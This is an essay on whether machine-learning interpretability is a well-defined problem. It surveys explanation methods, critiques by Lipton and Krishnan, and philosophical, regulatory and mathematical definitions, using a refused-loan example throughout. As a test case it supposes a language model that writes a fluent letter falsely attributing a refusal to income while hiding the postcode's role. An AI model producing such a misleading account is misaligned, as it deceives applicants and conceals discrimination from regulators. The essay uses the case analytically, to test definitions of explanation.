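# Is interpretability a well-defined problem, and does explainability need a universal definition?

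## What explanation methods do and what a well-defined problem is

Interpretability, also called explainability, is the aim of making a machine-learning model's behaviour understandable to people. Demand for it grew as banks, hospitals and courts began to use models that even their builders cannot follow. Researchers responded by developing many methods. For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who named 40 distinct techniques. The paper also finds no consensus on what counts as an explanation.

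Some people conclude from this that interpretability is several problems under one name, others that the field needs a general definition, and others that the difficulty goes away once someone states what a given explanation is for. To judge between these views, we need to know roughly what the methods compute and what makes a problem well defined.

### A function learned from examples

Most of the debate concerns supervised learning. For example, a bank may want to predict which loan applicants will repay. Its records of past borrowers list facts about each one (income, existing debts, missed payments), called features, and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted, called the target. A training program starts with a function that has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them until the function's output for each past borrower is close to the actual outcome. *Explainable AI needs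 formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) writes the result as a function f with parameters θ, where f(x) approximates the target y for features x. The aim is to make good predictions for new inputs whose outcomes are not yet known. Lenders call this credit scoring. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes it as modelling that yields a number or a yes-or-no verdict on a customer's creditworthiness.

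This procedure does not favour functions that a person can read. In a linear regression each feature has one weight, so anyone can see how an extra £1,000 of income changes the score. In a deep neural network the effect of that £1,000 depends on the applicant's other features, through many layers of non-linear steps. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, attributes the difficulty to this non-linearity and to the large number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, now an old language model, has 175 billion parameters, and an engineer would learn almost nothing by reading a list of them.

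Such a model is usually called a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. Publishing the code would end the secrecy but would not make the function less complicated.

### The main families of methods

**Interpretable models.** One response is to train a model simple enough to follow instead of a black box. Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A learning algorithm found these rules in data. Rudin reported that they were as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in US courts that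 takes in more than 130 factors. A model like this needs no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

The other families are post-hoc: they leave the trained model as it is, and a separate method produces an account of it afterwards.

**Feature attribution** methods give each input feature a score for its importance to the output. For example, a global method gives income one score for the whole model, while a local method gives it a separate score for each applicant. Two local methods dominate the literature.

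*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. To explain one prediction, LIME generates thousands of altered versions of the input and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, counting versions closer to the original input more heavily. The small model's weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of features in the small model so that a person could understand it. They claimed only local fidelity, meaning that the small model should match the model it explains near this input but may be quite wrong elsewhere.

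SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. Because the size of a step can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. Suppose the model gives applicants an average 60% chance of repaying and gives this one 30%. Revealing income first moves the figure to 40%, and debt then takes it to 30%. Revealing debt first moves it to 55%, and income then takes it to 30%. Income gets the average of 20 and 25 points, which is 22.5, and debt gets the average of 10 and 5, which is 7.5. Together they make up the 30-point difference between the average prediction and this applicant's. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only one scoring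 rule meets three conditions they considered desirable, one of which is that the effects add up in this way. Calculating the scores exactly usually takes too much computation, so their software approximates them, often by treating the features as independent.

A **counterfactual explanation** states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 a year and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The explanation describes how the decision depends on external facts without describing the model's internal logic, which suits laypeople and companies that would rather not publish their models. One decision can have many counterfactual explanations, since paying off a debt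 might also have secured the loan. Researchers use the term "recourse" when the change is something the person can actually do.

In **mechanistic interpretability**, researchers try to work out what a network's internal parts compute, much as an engineer reverse-engineers software. For any input, the network's artificial neurons take on numerical values called activations. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rewrite those activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. (Here "feature" means a pattern inside the network, not a column in the bank's records.) Researchers collect the inputs on which a feature is active, give it a label such as "mentions of debt", and can turn it up or down to see whether the output changes accordingly. They have to choose how sparse the combination should be and what architecture to use, and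 Moshkovitz and colleagues object that nobody has formally connected those choices to what the resulting features explain.

Smaller families include data attribution, which traces an output back to particular training examples. Research and practice currently favour different families. Of 617 explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, 31% dealt with concept-based methods, a group that includes sparse autoencoders, and 18% with feature attribution. Their survey had only 34 respondents, but about 70% of them used feature attribution, far above its 18% share of the papers.

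### Question, admissible answers, criterion

A well-defined problem has a question, a set of admissible answers, and a criterion that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In AI, the idea goes back at least to *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), where Herbert Simon called a problem well structured to the extent that it has features such as a definite test for any proposed solution, a mechanical way to apply that test, and a space that can represent both the starting point and the goal. Simon also held that how well structured a problem is depends on the abilities of the person or machine solving it.

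Classification, the task of assigning an input to one of several labels, has all three parts. When a bank asks whether an applicant will default, the admissible answers are yes and no, and the correct one depends on whether the borrower later defaults. An analyst can score any model by comparing its predictions with records held back from training. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which argues that interpretability has no agreed technical meaning, points out that the usual measures of performance need only predictions and true labels. Classification can still be difficult or unwise. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it cannot apply the criterion to them. Predicting default may also be a poor stand-in for what the bank wants, since a lender has to obey the law as well as predict correctly, and a count of correct predictions doesn't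 measure whether it does.

The request "explain this prediction" leaves all three parts unspecified. It could concern the model's arithmetic, the applicant's circumstances or some pattern among past borrowers. The answer could be a list of weights, a sentence or a diagram. If two methods return different lists, the request gives no way to decide which is right.

Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of the input relate to the output. This narrows the admissible answers a little but leaves open what makes an answer correct. Haufe and colleagues complain that the LIME paper never defines which features would be the correct ones to highlight, so the algorithm itself becomes the definition of importance. The complaint is fair, but LIME does minimise a stated quantity, the mismatch between the small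 model and the big one near the input plus a penalty for complexity, and anyone can check how well a given run has done. However, that quantity depends on how wide a neighbourhood counts as "near", and, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note, it is not clear what aspect of the explanation the width is supposed to control. Changing the width may give a different list of features, with no reason to prefer either list.

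SHAP is more tightly defined, because only one set of scores satisfies its three conditions. The proof of this establishes that the calculation is well defined, but no theorem about the scores can establish whether a refused applicant, or anyone else, was asking for the result of that calculation.

Counterfactual explanations come closest to a complete problem statement, which is to find the smallest change to the input that flips the output. Moshkovitz and colleagues present them as an example to follow. But "smallest" requires a measure of distance, which the statement doesn't specify, so somebody has to decide whether £15,000 more income is a bigger change than two fewer missed payments. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left that choice to the circumstances of the case, including which facts the person can change.

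*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. It counts a model as explainable if such a representation can be accurate, understandable to that audience and adequate to that purpose. The definition is general, but applying it to an actual refusal requires first naming an audience and a purpose.

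Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 77% propose a new method, but only 11% formally define what their explanations are meant to achieve. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they come from a language model's answers, which matched the researchers' own reading in 88% of a sample of only 25. An error rate of that size would still be too small to explain the gap between 11% and 77%.

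### One refused loan

Suppose the bank's model turns down the applicant who earns £30,000. Three people ask why.

The FCA's *Explaining why the computer says 'no'* (2019) suggests that even a sophisticated borrower who is refused a loan would probably prefer a short summary of what drove the decision to a full account of a complicated system, and would then ask what to change before applying again.

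The model's developer wants to know whether it works for the right reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data can score well in testing but be useless in a clinic. The bank's developer is looking for a similar column that should not be in the data, and for that purpose this applicant is only one case among thousands.

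The regulator asks "why" to find out whether sex or race unduly affects who gets a loan. A model that never receives race as an input may still receive a postcode, which can act as a proxy for race. A single refusal cannot show whether the model treats groups differently.

An explanation that helps one of these people can be useless to another. "You would have been approved at £45,000" gives the applicant a target, but the developer learns nothing from it about a stray column, and the regulator learns nothing about race. A complete list of the features the model uses would help the developer but wouldn't show the applicant what to do next. Haufe and colleagues consider a similar group, made up of a regulator, a physician and a developer, and conclude that no single explanation could answer all three. Each of the loan questions has its own formal version and its own test for a correct answer.

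### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Many writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" to mean the same thing. Those who distinguish them mostly use the first for simple models and the second for post-hoc methods. Rudin defines an interpretable model as one whose form its designers have constrained so that people can use or follow it, and an explanation as a second model that imitates a black box. Rudin thinks the word "explanation" makes the second model sound better than it is, since it may rely on quite different features from the original, and would rather call it a summary of predictions. Moshkovitz and colleagues make the same distinction but are less critical of post-hoc methods, because no one yet knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design.

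Researchers' terms do not follow this distinction. Mechanistic interpretability is post-hoc despite its name, because it studies networks that are already trained. Lipton counts both transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?") as interpretability.

Regulators use the terms differently again. For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, interpretability concerns how a model arrived at an output and explainability concerns why it produced it. They note that NIST, the US standards institute, reverses the two. The official definitions of explainability they collect also disagree. US banking agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to what the developer wanted to know about the refused loan. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, defines it as giving the people affected easily understood information about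 how an outcome came about, which is much closer to the applicant's question.

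## The case that interpretability is not one coherent problem

The applicant, the developer and the regulator who asked about the refused loan wanted different things. If they are typical, "make the model interpretable" may cover several requests with little in common. Lipton makes this case in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* by examining why people in the machine-learning literature want interpretability and which models they call interpretable.

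### What people want it for

Lipton finds five motives for seeking interpretability. One is trust, which can itself mean several things. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, test results are enough and interpretability adds nothing. It may instead mean feeling at ease with the model, or expecting it to do well at what its users care about. Someone who hands over control to a model may also care which cases it gets wrong. They lose nothing by handing over control if the model errs only where people also err, but they should keep supervising it if it errs on cases that people find easy.

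Scientists often want to find causes, and they hope that a model trained on associations will give them hypotheses to test. A simple regression, for example, might suggest the hypothesis that smoking causes lung cancer. But the associations a model learns may not be causal, since an unobserved factor may be responsible for both variables.

Transferability is the hope that a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction matched the records because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide which patients get priority, asthmatic patients would lose the treatment that had made the prediction true.

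The remaining motives are informativeness and fairness. A doctor may want a diagnostic model to provide more than a diagnosis, such as similar past cases. A court that detains people based on predictions that they will reoffend needs assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race, and a measure of their accuracy offers little such assurance.

These motives are related because, as Lipton observes, people ask for interpretability when the training objective leaves out something they care about. But what it leaves out differs from case to case, so an answer that gives a scientist a cause to test may give the court no assurance about race.

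### What people call interpretable

The properties that lead people to call a model interpretable are just as varied. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step of the prediction in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, as when mathematicians can prove that training a linear model arrives at a single solution. Post-hoc explanations, such as text, pictures or similar examples, may be useful without revealing how the model works. Lipton adds that people lack all three kinds of transparency. If people are interpretable, it is because they can explain a decision afterwards, and that explanation may come from a different process than the decision did.

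A model can be interpretable in one sense and still fail to serve some of the five motives, which suggests that interpretability is not one thing. For example, a person can work through a small linear model by hand and learn nothing about causes. Similar cases can teach a doctor a good deal without revealing any mechanism. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a close relative of linear regression. But the model's transparency does not protect its predictions from borrowers who raise their scores without becoming any better able to repay, such as by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount.

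Lipton's best evidence is a comparison of linear models with deep neural networks, because most people assume that the linear model is the interpretable one. Linear models do have greater algorithmic transparency. Simulatability depends on size, since nobody can work through a linear model with many thousands of features, and a compact network may be easier to follow. Networks can be more decomposable because they usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, whose meaning is plain. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match the network's accuracy, and a weight on an obscure feature is hard to interpret. Networks also suit some post-hoc methods better, because they learn representations that researchers can visualise or use to find similar cases.

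Even the weight on a simple feature can mislead. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. Suppose 80% of 1,000 old people and 20% of 1,000 young people are vaccinated, and the vaccine cuts the risk of flu from 20% to 15% for the old and from 5% to 3% for the young. A linear model given only vaccination status will add 4.6 percentage points of risk for the vaccinated, because most of them are old. If age is added as a second feature, the weight on vaccination becomes minus 3.5 points. Both models are easy to read, but anyone who took the first model's weight as the effect of the vaccine would wrongly conclude that it raises the risk of flu.

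Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, thinks such examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Size makes every kind of model harder to follow, and unstable weights are a problem for what we can learn about the world from a model, which is separate from understanding the model itself. Räz narrows the question to how well a person can grasp the function a trained model computes. Linear models do well by that measure because a single weight gives a feature's effect for every input.

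This is a good answer for linear models. But people understand decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, so differently that Räz treats the two kinds of model as separate paradigms of interpretability. He concludes that even his minimal notion is heterogeneous, although one can spell it out clearly for a particular class of models. Räz looked sympathetically for a common core, but his result confirms Lipton's diagnosis, while making it less gloomy.

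Lipton advises that anyone who claims interpretability should first fix a specific definition. They can then show a form of transparency directly, while anyone who offers a post-hoc method should state its objective and give evidence that the method achieves it. On this view, interpretability is several problems, some of which may be well defined.

### Solutions before questions

Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, asks why researchers had so rarely followed such advice. The title refers to a stock justification for the field, that a doctor will not accept "my neural network says this patient has cancer" without knowing why. Lipton replies that few researchers had asked doctors what they would accept. He adds that researchers had produced technical solutions before posing the technical questions, and that some papers offered only an appealing picture as proof that a model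 was interpretable.

In a mature field, developers can work in isolation from users with little harm. An engineer can build a classifier for ripe and unripe fruit without knowing much about the produce industry, because the engineer and the industry agree on what the classifier should do. Developers and users have no such agreement about what explanations should do. Some users may even want something that no explanation method could supply, such as proof that a lending model understands what a loan is.

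In a 2018 revision of *Mythos*, Lipton adds that researchers working on text explanations had avoided the question of whether the explanations were correct, sometimes by asking people which ones they preferred. Preference gives researchers a criterion, but people may well prefer a false explanation to a true one.

Lipton also criticizes the field's detractors, who point out that human decisions are not interpretable either and ask why machines should have to meet a higher standard. Yet they still ask other people for their reasons. Every speaker at the conference where Lipton presented the paper could explain why they had submitted their work and how they had expected this to lead to their attending. They could do so because they know how the world works, even though the human brain is neither simple nor decomposable. By contrast, a linear model is simple, but it does not explain what in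 the world its predictions depend on. "Humans are uninterpretable" and "linear models are interpretable" are each true in one sense and false in another, and neither camp had said which sense it meant.

### Krishnan's argument

Lipton wanted researchers to choose their definitions. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, asks whether they need the concept at all. The argument has five premises:

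1. "Interpretable" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms.
2. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can check whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, captures it.
3. An account of what caused an output is not a justification of the output.
4. In many cases people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination.
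5. They can pursue those ends in ways that do not involve interpreting the algorithm.

Krishnan concludes that talking about a "black box problem" confuses one possible solution with the problem and so obscures other solutions. Where possible, Krishnan recommends directly discussing the ends interpretability is meant to serve. This conclusion is more modest than the paper's title, *Against Interpretability*, suggests. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary with the same title, quotes Krishnan's statement that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

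### Can a vague concept guide research?

Definitions of interpretability often only replace the term with another word. Defining an interpretable model as one people can understand, for example, leaves open whether they should understand the prediction, the inner workings or the reasons for the result. Suppose a researcher proposes that a list of at most five rules is interpretable. The rules are easy to count, but according to Krishnan nobody can tell whether a limit of five is the right way to make the concept precise.

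This seems too strong. Medicine has no agreed definition of health, yet doctors keep using measures such as blood pressure and lung capacity because these sort the clear cases correctly and predict things that patients care about. Interpretability has clear cases too. A person can follow Rudin's three-rule list but cannot follow GPT-3 by reading its parameters, so a measure that ranked GPT-3 as more readable would be wrong. Vagueness causes problems in disputed cases, such as whether a linear model with 500 engineered features is more interpretable than a small network. Researchers have to say what the comparison is for to settle those cases, much as doctors do when a drug lowers blood pressure but leaves patients dizzy.

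Several philosophers have tried to supply the missing account. Fleisher proposes a unified account that treats understanding as the fundamental concept, so that researchers can draw on existing philosophical work about it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher offer a general definition. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, also define interpretability through understanding, but they warn that this helps little until we know what understanding is. They also accept that the work may never produce a unified picture. Their proposal therefore weakens Krishnan's first premise without showing that interpretability is a single problem.

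### Causes and justifications

If an engineer traced the refused applicant's data through the whole network and showed exactly how the activations produced a 30% chance of repayment, the causal account would be complete, but it would not establish whether the bank had good grounds to refuse. Krishnan compares such an account to that of a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. If the trace runs through the applicant's postcode, somebody still has to decide whether a lender may take postcodes into account, and more detail about the network will not settle that question.

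Mechanistic interpretability falls on the causal side of this gap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the practice of producing explanations that are, among other things, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Such an explanation could be correct without justifying the network's output. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) tries to connect causal explanation with justification. Its method calculates how strongly each neuron supports a proposition, such as that an image shows the digit 2. This describes the network's workings in terms of reasons, but a neuron might strongly support "this applicant will default" because of a postcode. Even after the method had found that reason, we would still have to judge whether it was a good one.

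Causes still matter to justification. Beisbart and Räz agree that people affected by a decision want the reasons that justify it, but they argue that giving those reasons requires some explanation of how the decision came about. In *Mythos*, for example, Lipton cites reports that when colleges attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership", this often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A rejected student who heard that others had shown more leadership received a respectable justification, but it had not produced the decision, and only evidence about causes could reveal that. The evidence need not fully explain how the college decides, since showing that race affected the result would be enough to discredit the leadership justification.

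Krishnan is right that a causal account cannot replace a justification, but without some causal evidence we cannot tell whether a justification gives the real reasons or hides them.

### Can people reach the ends another way?

Krishnan's claim about ends is most convincing for discrimination. A regulator can compare a lender's approval rates across groups, look for bias in the training data and run the model on synthetic applicants, all without knowing how the model works. Buijsman largely agrees in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023), which responds to each of Krishnan's ends in turn, but he notes that such tests may miss problems that an explanation would help to find.

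For justification, Krishnan appeals to reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A doctor could then accept an accurate model's diagnosis much as we accept a thermometer's reading. Buijsman objects that we can infer little about a single output from a model's average accuracy. Software can flag a patient unlike those in the training data, but it cannot show whether the model handled that patient sensibly. Insight into the model's processing might show this, though Buijsman concedes that whether people with such insight catch more mistakes is partly an empirical question.

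They disagree more sharply about how to combine a model's output with human judgement. Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which signs each relied on. If a doctor and a model reach the same diagnosis from different signs, their agreement counts as independent evidence, and if they used the same signs, it counts for less. Buijsman raises the case where both use the same signs but disagree. We would then want to know which of them weighed the signs better, and we can't learn that from a list of the signs they used.

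A later paper, *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), cites experiments in which people who saw feature scores or counterfactuals made little or no better use of a model's advice. Buijsman takes this as evidence against Krishnan's remedy, but it seems to count at least as strongly against the explanation methods. He replies that the methods failed to produce understanding, since the participants were also no better at predicting the model's outputs. If he is right, the experiments do not show whether understanding would have helped.

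Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick" for a different reason. They suggest that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money, which people sensibly earn before they know what they will spend it on. The comparison has some merit, since knowing which columns a lending model relies on can help a developer find a stray ID number and a regulator find a proxy for race. But money is useful to nearly everyone who has it, whereas Lipton gives examples of properties that serve one purpose and do nothing for another.

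They also suggest that interpretability may be valuable in itself. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, defends a similar view, arguing that unexplainable systems can be dehumanising. Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, disagree because explanations are not always useful, appropriate or wanted. If Colaner is right, explanations do not matter only as a means, but the problem is no better defined, because Colaner treats what kind of explanation is worth having as a separate question.

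Some people start from the ends, as Krishnan recommends, and still conclude that understanding is needed. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity can undermine two goals in medicine, building models that work beyond the setting of their training data and having clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that safety requires understanding how a system functions as a whole. Krishnan also allows exceptions, including the use of machine learning to find causal explanations in science, though that one is disputed. According to Beisbart and Räz, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can learn about melanoma from a network they barely understand, provided they have good evidence of how the model relates to the disease.

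Contesting a decision is a stronger example of a purpose that requires reasons. An applicant needs only access to the bank's records to object to a wrong income figure. But someone who accepts every figure and thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion from them has to know how the bank reached it. For this kind of objection, Buijsman (2026) sees no good alternative to an explanation.

The explanation can also come from a person instead of the model. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI system screens claims. The insurer automatically pays those that score high enough and passes the rest to an employee, who assesses them without the AI's help. Every customer with a rejected claim can therefore get reasons from the person who rejected it. Buijsman offers this as a way to satisfy critics of opaque AI. It is also the kind of solution that Krishnan expects people to overlook when they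 concentrate on interpretability, because it has a person make the rejections and leaves the model as opaque as before.

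## The case for a general definition

Krishnan thinks that researchers could often pursue the goals of interpretability without using the concept. Others think the same confusion about the concept calls for a general definition, and several teams have proposed definitions meant to hold for every model, audience and purpose.

### What goes wrong without one

Suppose two teams each announce a good method for explaining the bank's lending model. One team measured how closely a simple copy matches the original, and the other asked refused applicants whether the explanation helped them. Nobody can tell from these results which method is better, because the teams measured different things under one name. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, write that the field's methods address an "under-specified problem" and that its researchers judge success by ad hoc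 measures. *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) attributes ill-posed questions and cluttered taxonomies to the lack of formal definitions. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, go further and call the field itself ill-posed, because its definitions give no way to test whether a model is interpretable or to design one that is.

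Standards and laws also need terms with fixed meanings. If "explain" has no settled meaning, one lender can meet a duty to explain with a table of weights and another with a single sentence. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published a vocabulary for AI that the writers of other standards could use (ISO/IEC, 2022). Three years later, in a technical specification on explainability, they still reported "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field (ISO/IEC, 2025). The specification offers help with regulatory requirements whether the regulator calls them explainability, interpretability or transparency.

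The most serious complaint is that, without a definition, a developer can call almost any output an explanation. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that infinitely many explanations fit a given decision, much as infinitely many curves pass through a single point. Only one matches the process that produced the decision, and someone who receives an explanation may not be able to tell whether it is that one.

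### Two test cases

A general definition should fit the cases we already know roughly how to judge. For example, in a linear lending model with 500 features, a developer can look up any weight, but nobody can hold the whole sum in mind. A good definition should account for both facts, or at least make clear for whom the model counts as interpretable.

A definition of explainability is flawed if it counts a fluent but false account of a decision as a good explanation. For example, a bank's model might refuse an applicant because of their postcode, and a language model might then write a clear, courteous letter attributing the refusal to low income. The applicant understands the letter, believes it and tries to earn more, which will not get them the loan. The letter also hides the role of the postcode from the regulator.

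### Definitions from philosophy and data analysis

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that philosophers of science had already done much of the work. They take four established accounts of scientific explanation and apply them to a neural network that sorts mammograms by breast density:

- In a deductive-nomological explanation, the result follows logically from laws and facts. The network's weights act as the laws, the pixel values are the facts, and the classification follows by calculation.
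- An inductive-statistical explanation shows that something was probable. Details of the training procedure and the training images explain why the network's outputs are likely to be accurate.
- A causal-mechanical explanation traces the signals that pass from node to node and interact.
- A new-mechanist explanation describes the network's parts and what they do, from the arrival of the image to the final classification.

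None of these accounts sets a limit on complexity. A deduction with a million premises is still a deduction, so Erasmus and colleagues conclude that neural networks, however large, are already explainable. Complexity reduces understanding, which depends on the person as well as on the explanation. Their remedy is interpretation, which they define as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". One way is to explain less. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number. If we consider only positive inputs, we can replace |x| with x. Another way is to replace the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs. Erasmus and colleagues find Krishnan's case for other solutions compelling, but they do not think it is a reason to stop defining interpretability.

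By this definition, the 500-feature model is explainable because anyone can write out the weights and derive the score. It is also interpretable if someone can provide an easier explanation, such as the ten largest contributions to one applicant's score. These verdicts are defensible, but GPT-3 is explainable in the same sense, and the definition does not specify how much easier an interpretation must be. It would therefore give little help to a bank choosing between a linear model and a deep network. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, make a similar complaint about broad definitions, noting that people understand how neural networks operate but still call them black boxes.

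The false letter fails, as it should, because Erasmus and colleagues require an explanation to map accurately onto the world. However, they also allow explanations to use simpler functions, and suggest judging such a function by how close its outputs are to the network's. If most people in the applicant's postcode have low incomes, a rule about income might reproduce nearly all of the refusals even though the model ignores income. The letter's false explanation could then qualify as an approximation.

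Sokol and Flach make understanding part of the definition. They define explainability as reasoning applied to transparent insights into a model, in light of a person's background knowledge, in a process that "engenders understanding in a selected group of explainees". A small decision tree can meet this condition while a huge one does not, although both are transparent. The 500-feature model is therefore explainable under Erasmus and colleagues' definition, but under Sokol and Flach's it is not explainable to most audiences. A general definition can end the confusion only if people agree on which one to use.

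The letter also fails to meet this definition if an "insight into a model" has to be true. But Sokol and Flach want researchers to evaluate explanations by the understanding people gain, and a careless study might just ask applicants whether they understood the letter, to which they would say yes. A better study would ask them to predict what the model would do if their income rose.

Murdoch and colleagues offered a methodological definition in 2019, based on the practice of data analysis. They define interpretable machine learning as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model, where relevance depends on the audience and the problem. They also require an interpretation to describe the model accurately. The letter fails that requirement. The 500 weights meet it, but their relevance depends on who is asking, so the definition doesn't settle whether the model itself is interpretable.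 Barbiero and colleagues read the same work as requiring that a person be able to simulate the entire decision process, which would rule out the 500-feature model. That reading seems too strict, because Murdoch and colleagues also allow post-hoc methods, according to Laub and colleagues.

### Official definitions

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out NIST's position, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) define an explanation as the "evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process", a definition they call "deliberately broad". Under their Explanation principle, an explainable system has to supply something of this kind. The other three principles concern quality. An explanation should be meaningful to its intended audience and accurately reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should stay within its knowledge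 limits. For example, a program built to identify birds should not name a species when shown an apple.

Both test cases satisfy the Explanation principle, which Phillips and colleagues state does not depend on whether an explanation is correct or intelligible. The cases differ on the principles of meaning and accuracy. The letter is meaningful but inaccurate. The list of 500 weights is accurate, and it may be meaningful to a statistician but not to the applicant.

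These verdicts are sensible, but they don't include a way to measure either property. Phillips and colleagues noted that researchers had standard measures for the accuracy of a system's decisions but were still developing them for the accuracy of explanations. They also allow a simple explanation to omit details that matter only to experts, which is reasonable, since a professor of neuroscience explains a finding differently to a colleague and to a friend. But they give no rule for when an omission, such as leaving out the postcode, makes a simplification false.

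In the 2025 specification, ISO/IEC define explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The 500-feature model can't be judged against this definition until someone names the audience, and the specification lists ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, auditors and the people whom a decision affects. The letter fails if "the reasons" means the real reasons, as it most naturally does, but the definition provides no way to check whether the reasons given are the real ones. A draft of the specification (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers over-interpretation and excessive persuasion in an "informative" annex, which provides background rather than requirements.

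### Mathematical definitions

Mathematical proposals are meant to supply the missing test. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines interpretability as "inference equivariance", which compares two routes from an applicant's data to a prediction. On one route, the model makes its prediction and we translate the result into the user's terms. On the other, we translate the data into the user's terms first, and the user predicts what the model will do. If m is the model, h is the user and τ is the translation, the model is interpretable for that user when

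h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x.

The false letter fails this test. An applicant who believes it will expect approval at a higher income, but the model will reject them again.

Checking every input is impossible for all but the smallest models. Even a 10-by-10 grid of black or white pixels allows 2<sup>100</sup> images, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A user might also predict a model's outputs without understanding how it produces them. For these reasons, Barbiero and colleagues add three more conditions. An interpretable model should keep only the information that matters for its task, which leaves fewer cases to check. Its concepts should mean what the user means by them, and the user should be able to reason about its structure. They call the four conditions symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a change of description.

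To illustrate the condition about structure, they use a model whose output is high when exactly one of two yes-or-no facts is true. An example would be a fraud detector that raises an alarm when only one of two databases lists an applicant as employed. A student who can only add up points for each fact cannot reproduce this, because if each listing alone raises the score, both together should raise it further, but the detector's score falls back. A researcher who can also subtract points when both facts are true can reproduce the detector exactly, so the same model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

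The 500-feature model has a suitable structure if we specify only that the user reasons in linear terms, but not if we also limit the user to ten terms. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to settling this by remarking that no human could meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions, but it does not give a number at which a rule becomes too long. Its theory is a template in which a designer states premises about a particular user and derives the conditions a model must meet. Different premises produce different theories, "much as changing Euclid's postulates yields different geometries". Barbiero and colleagues used the theory to build language models that performed as well as comparable opaque ones, so a definition of this kind can guide design.

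Some people object that no universal definition is possible because interpretability depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that their definition already refers to the user. This reply works for the definition's form, which is the same for everyone. But whether a particular model counts as interpretable still depends on who describes the user, and the mathematics does not determine whether to describe the applicant, the developer or the regulator.

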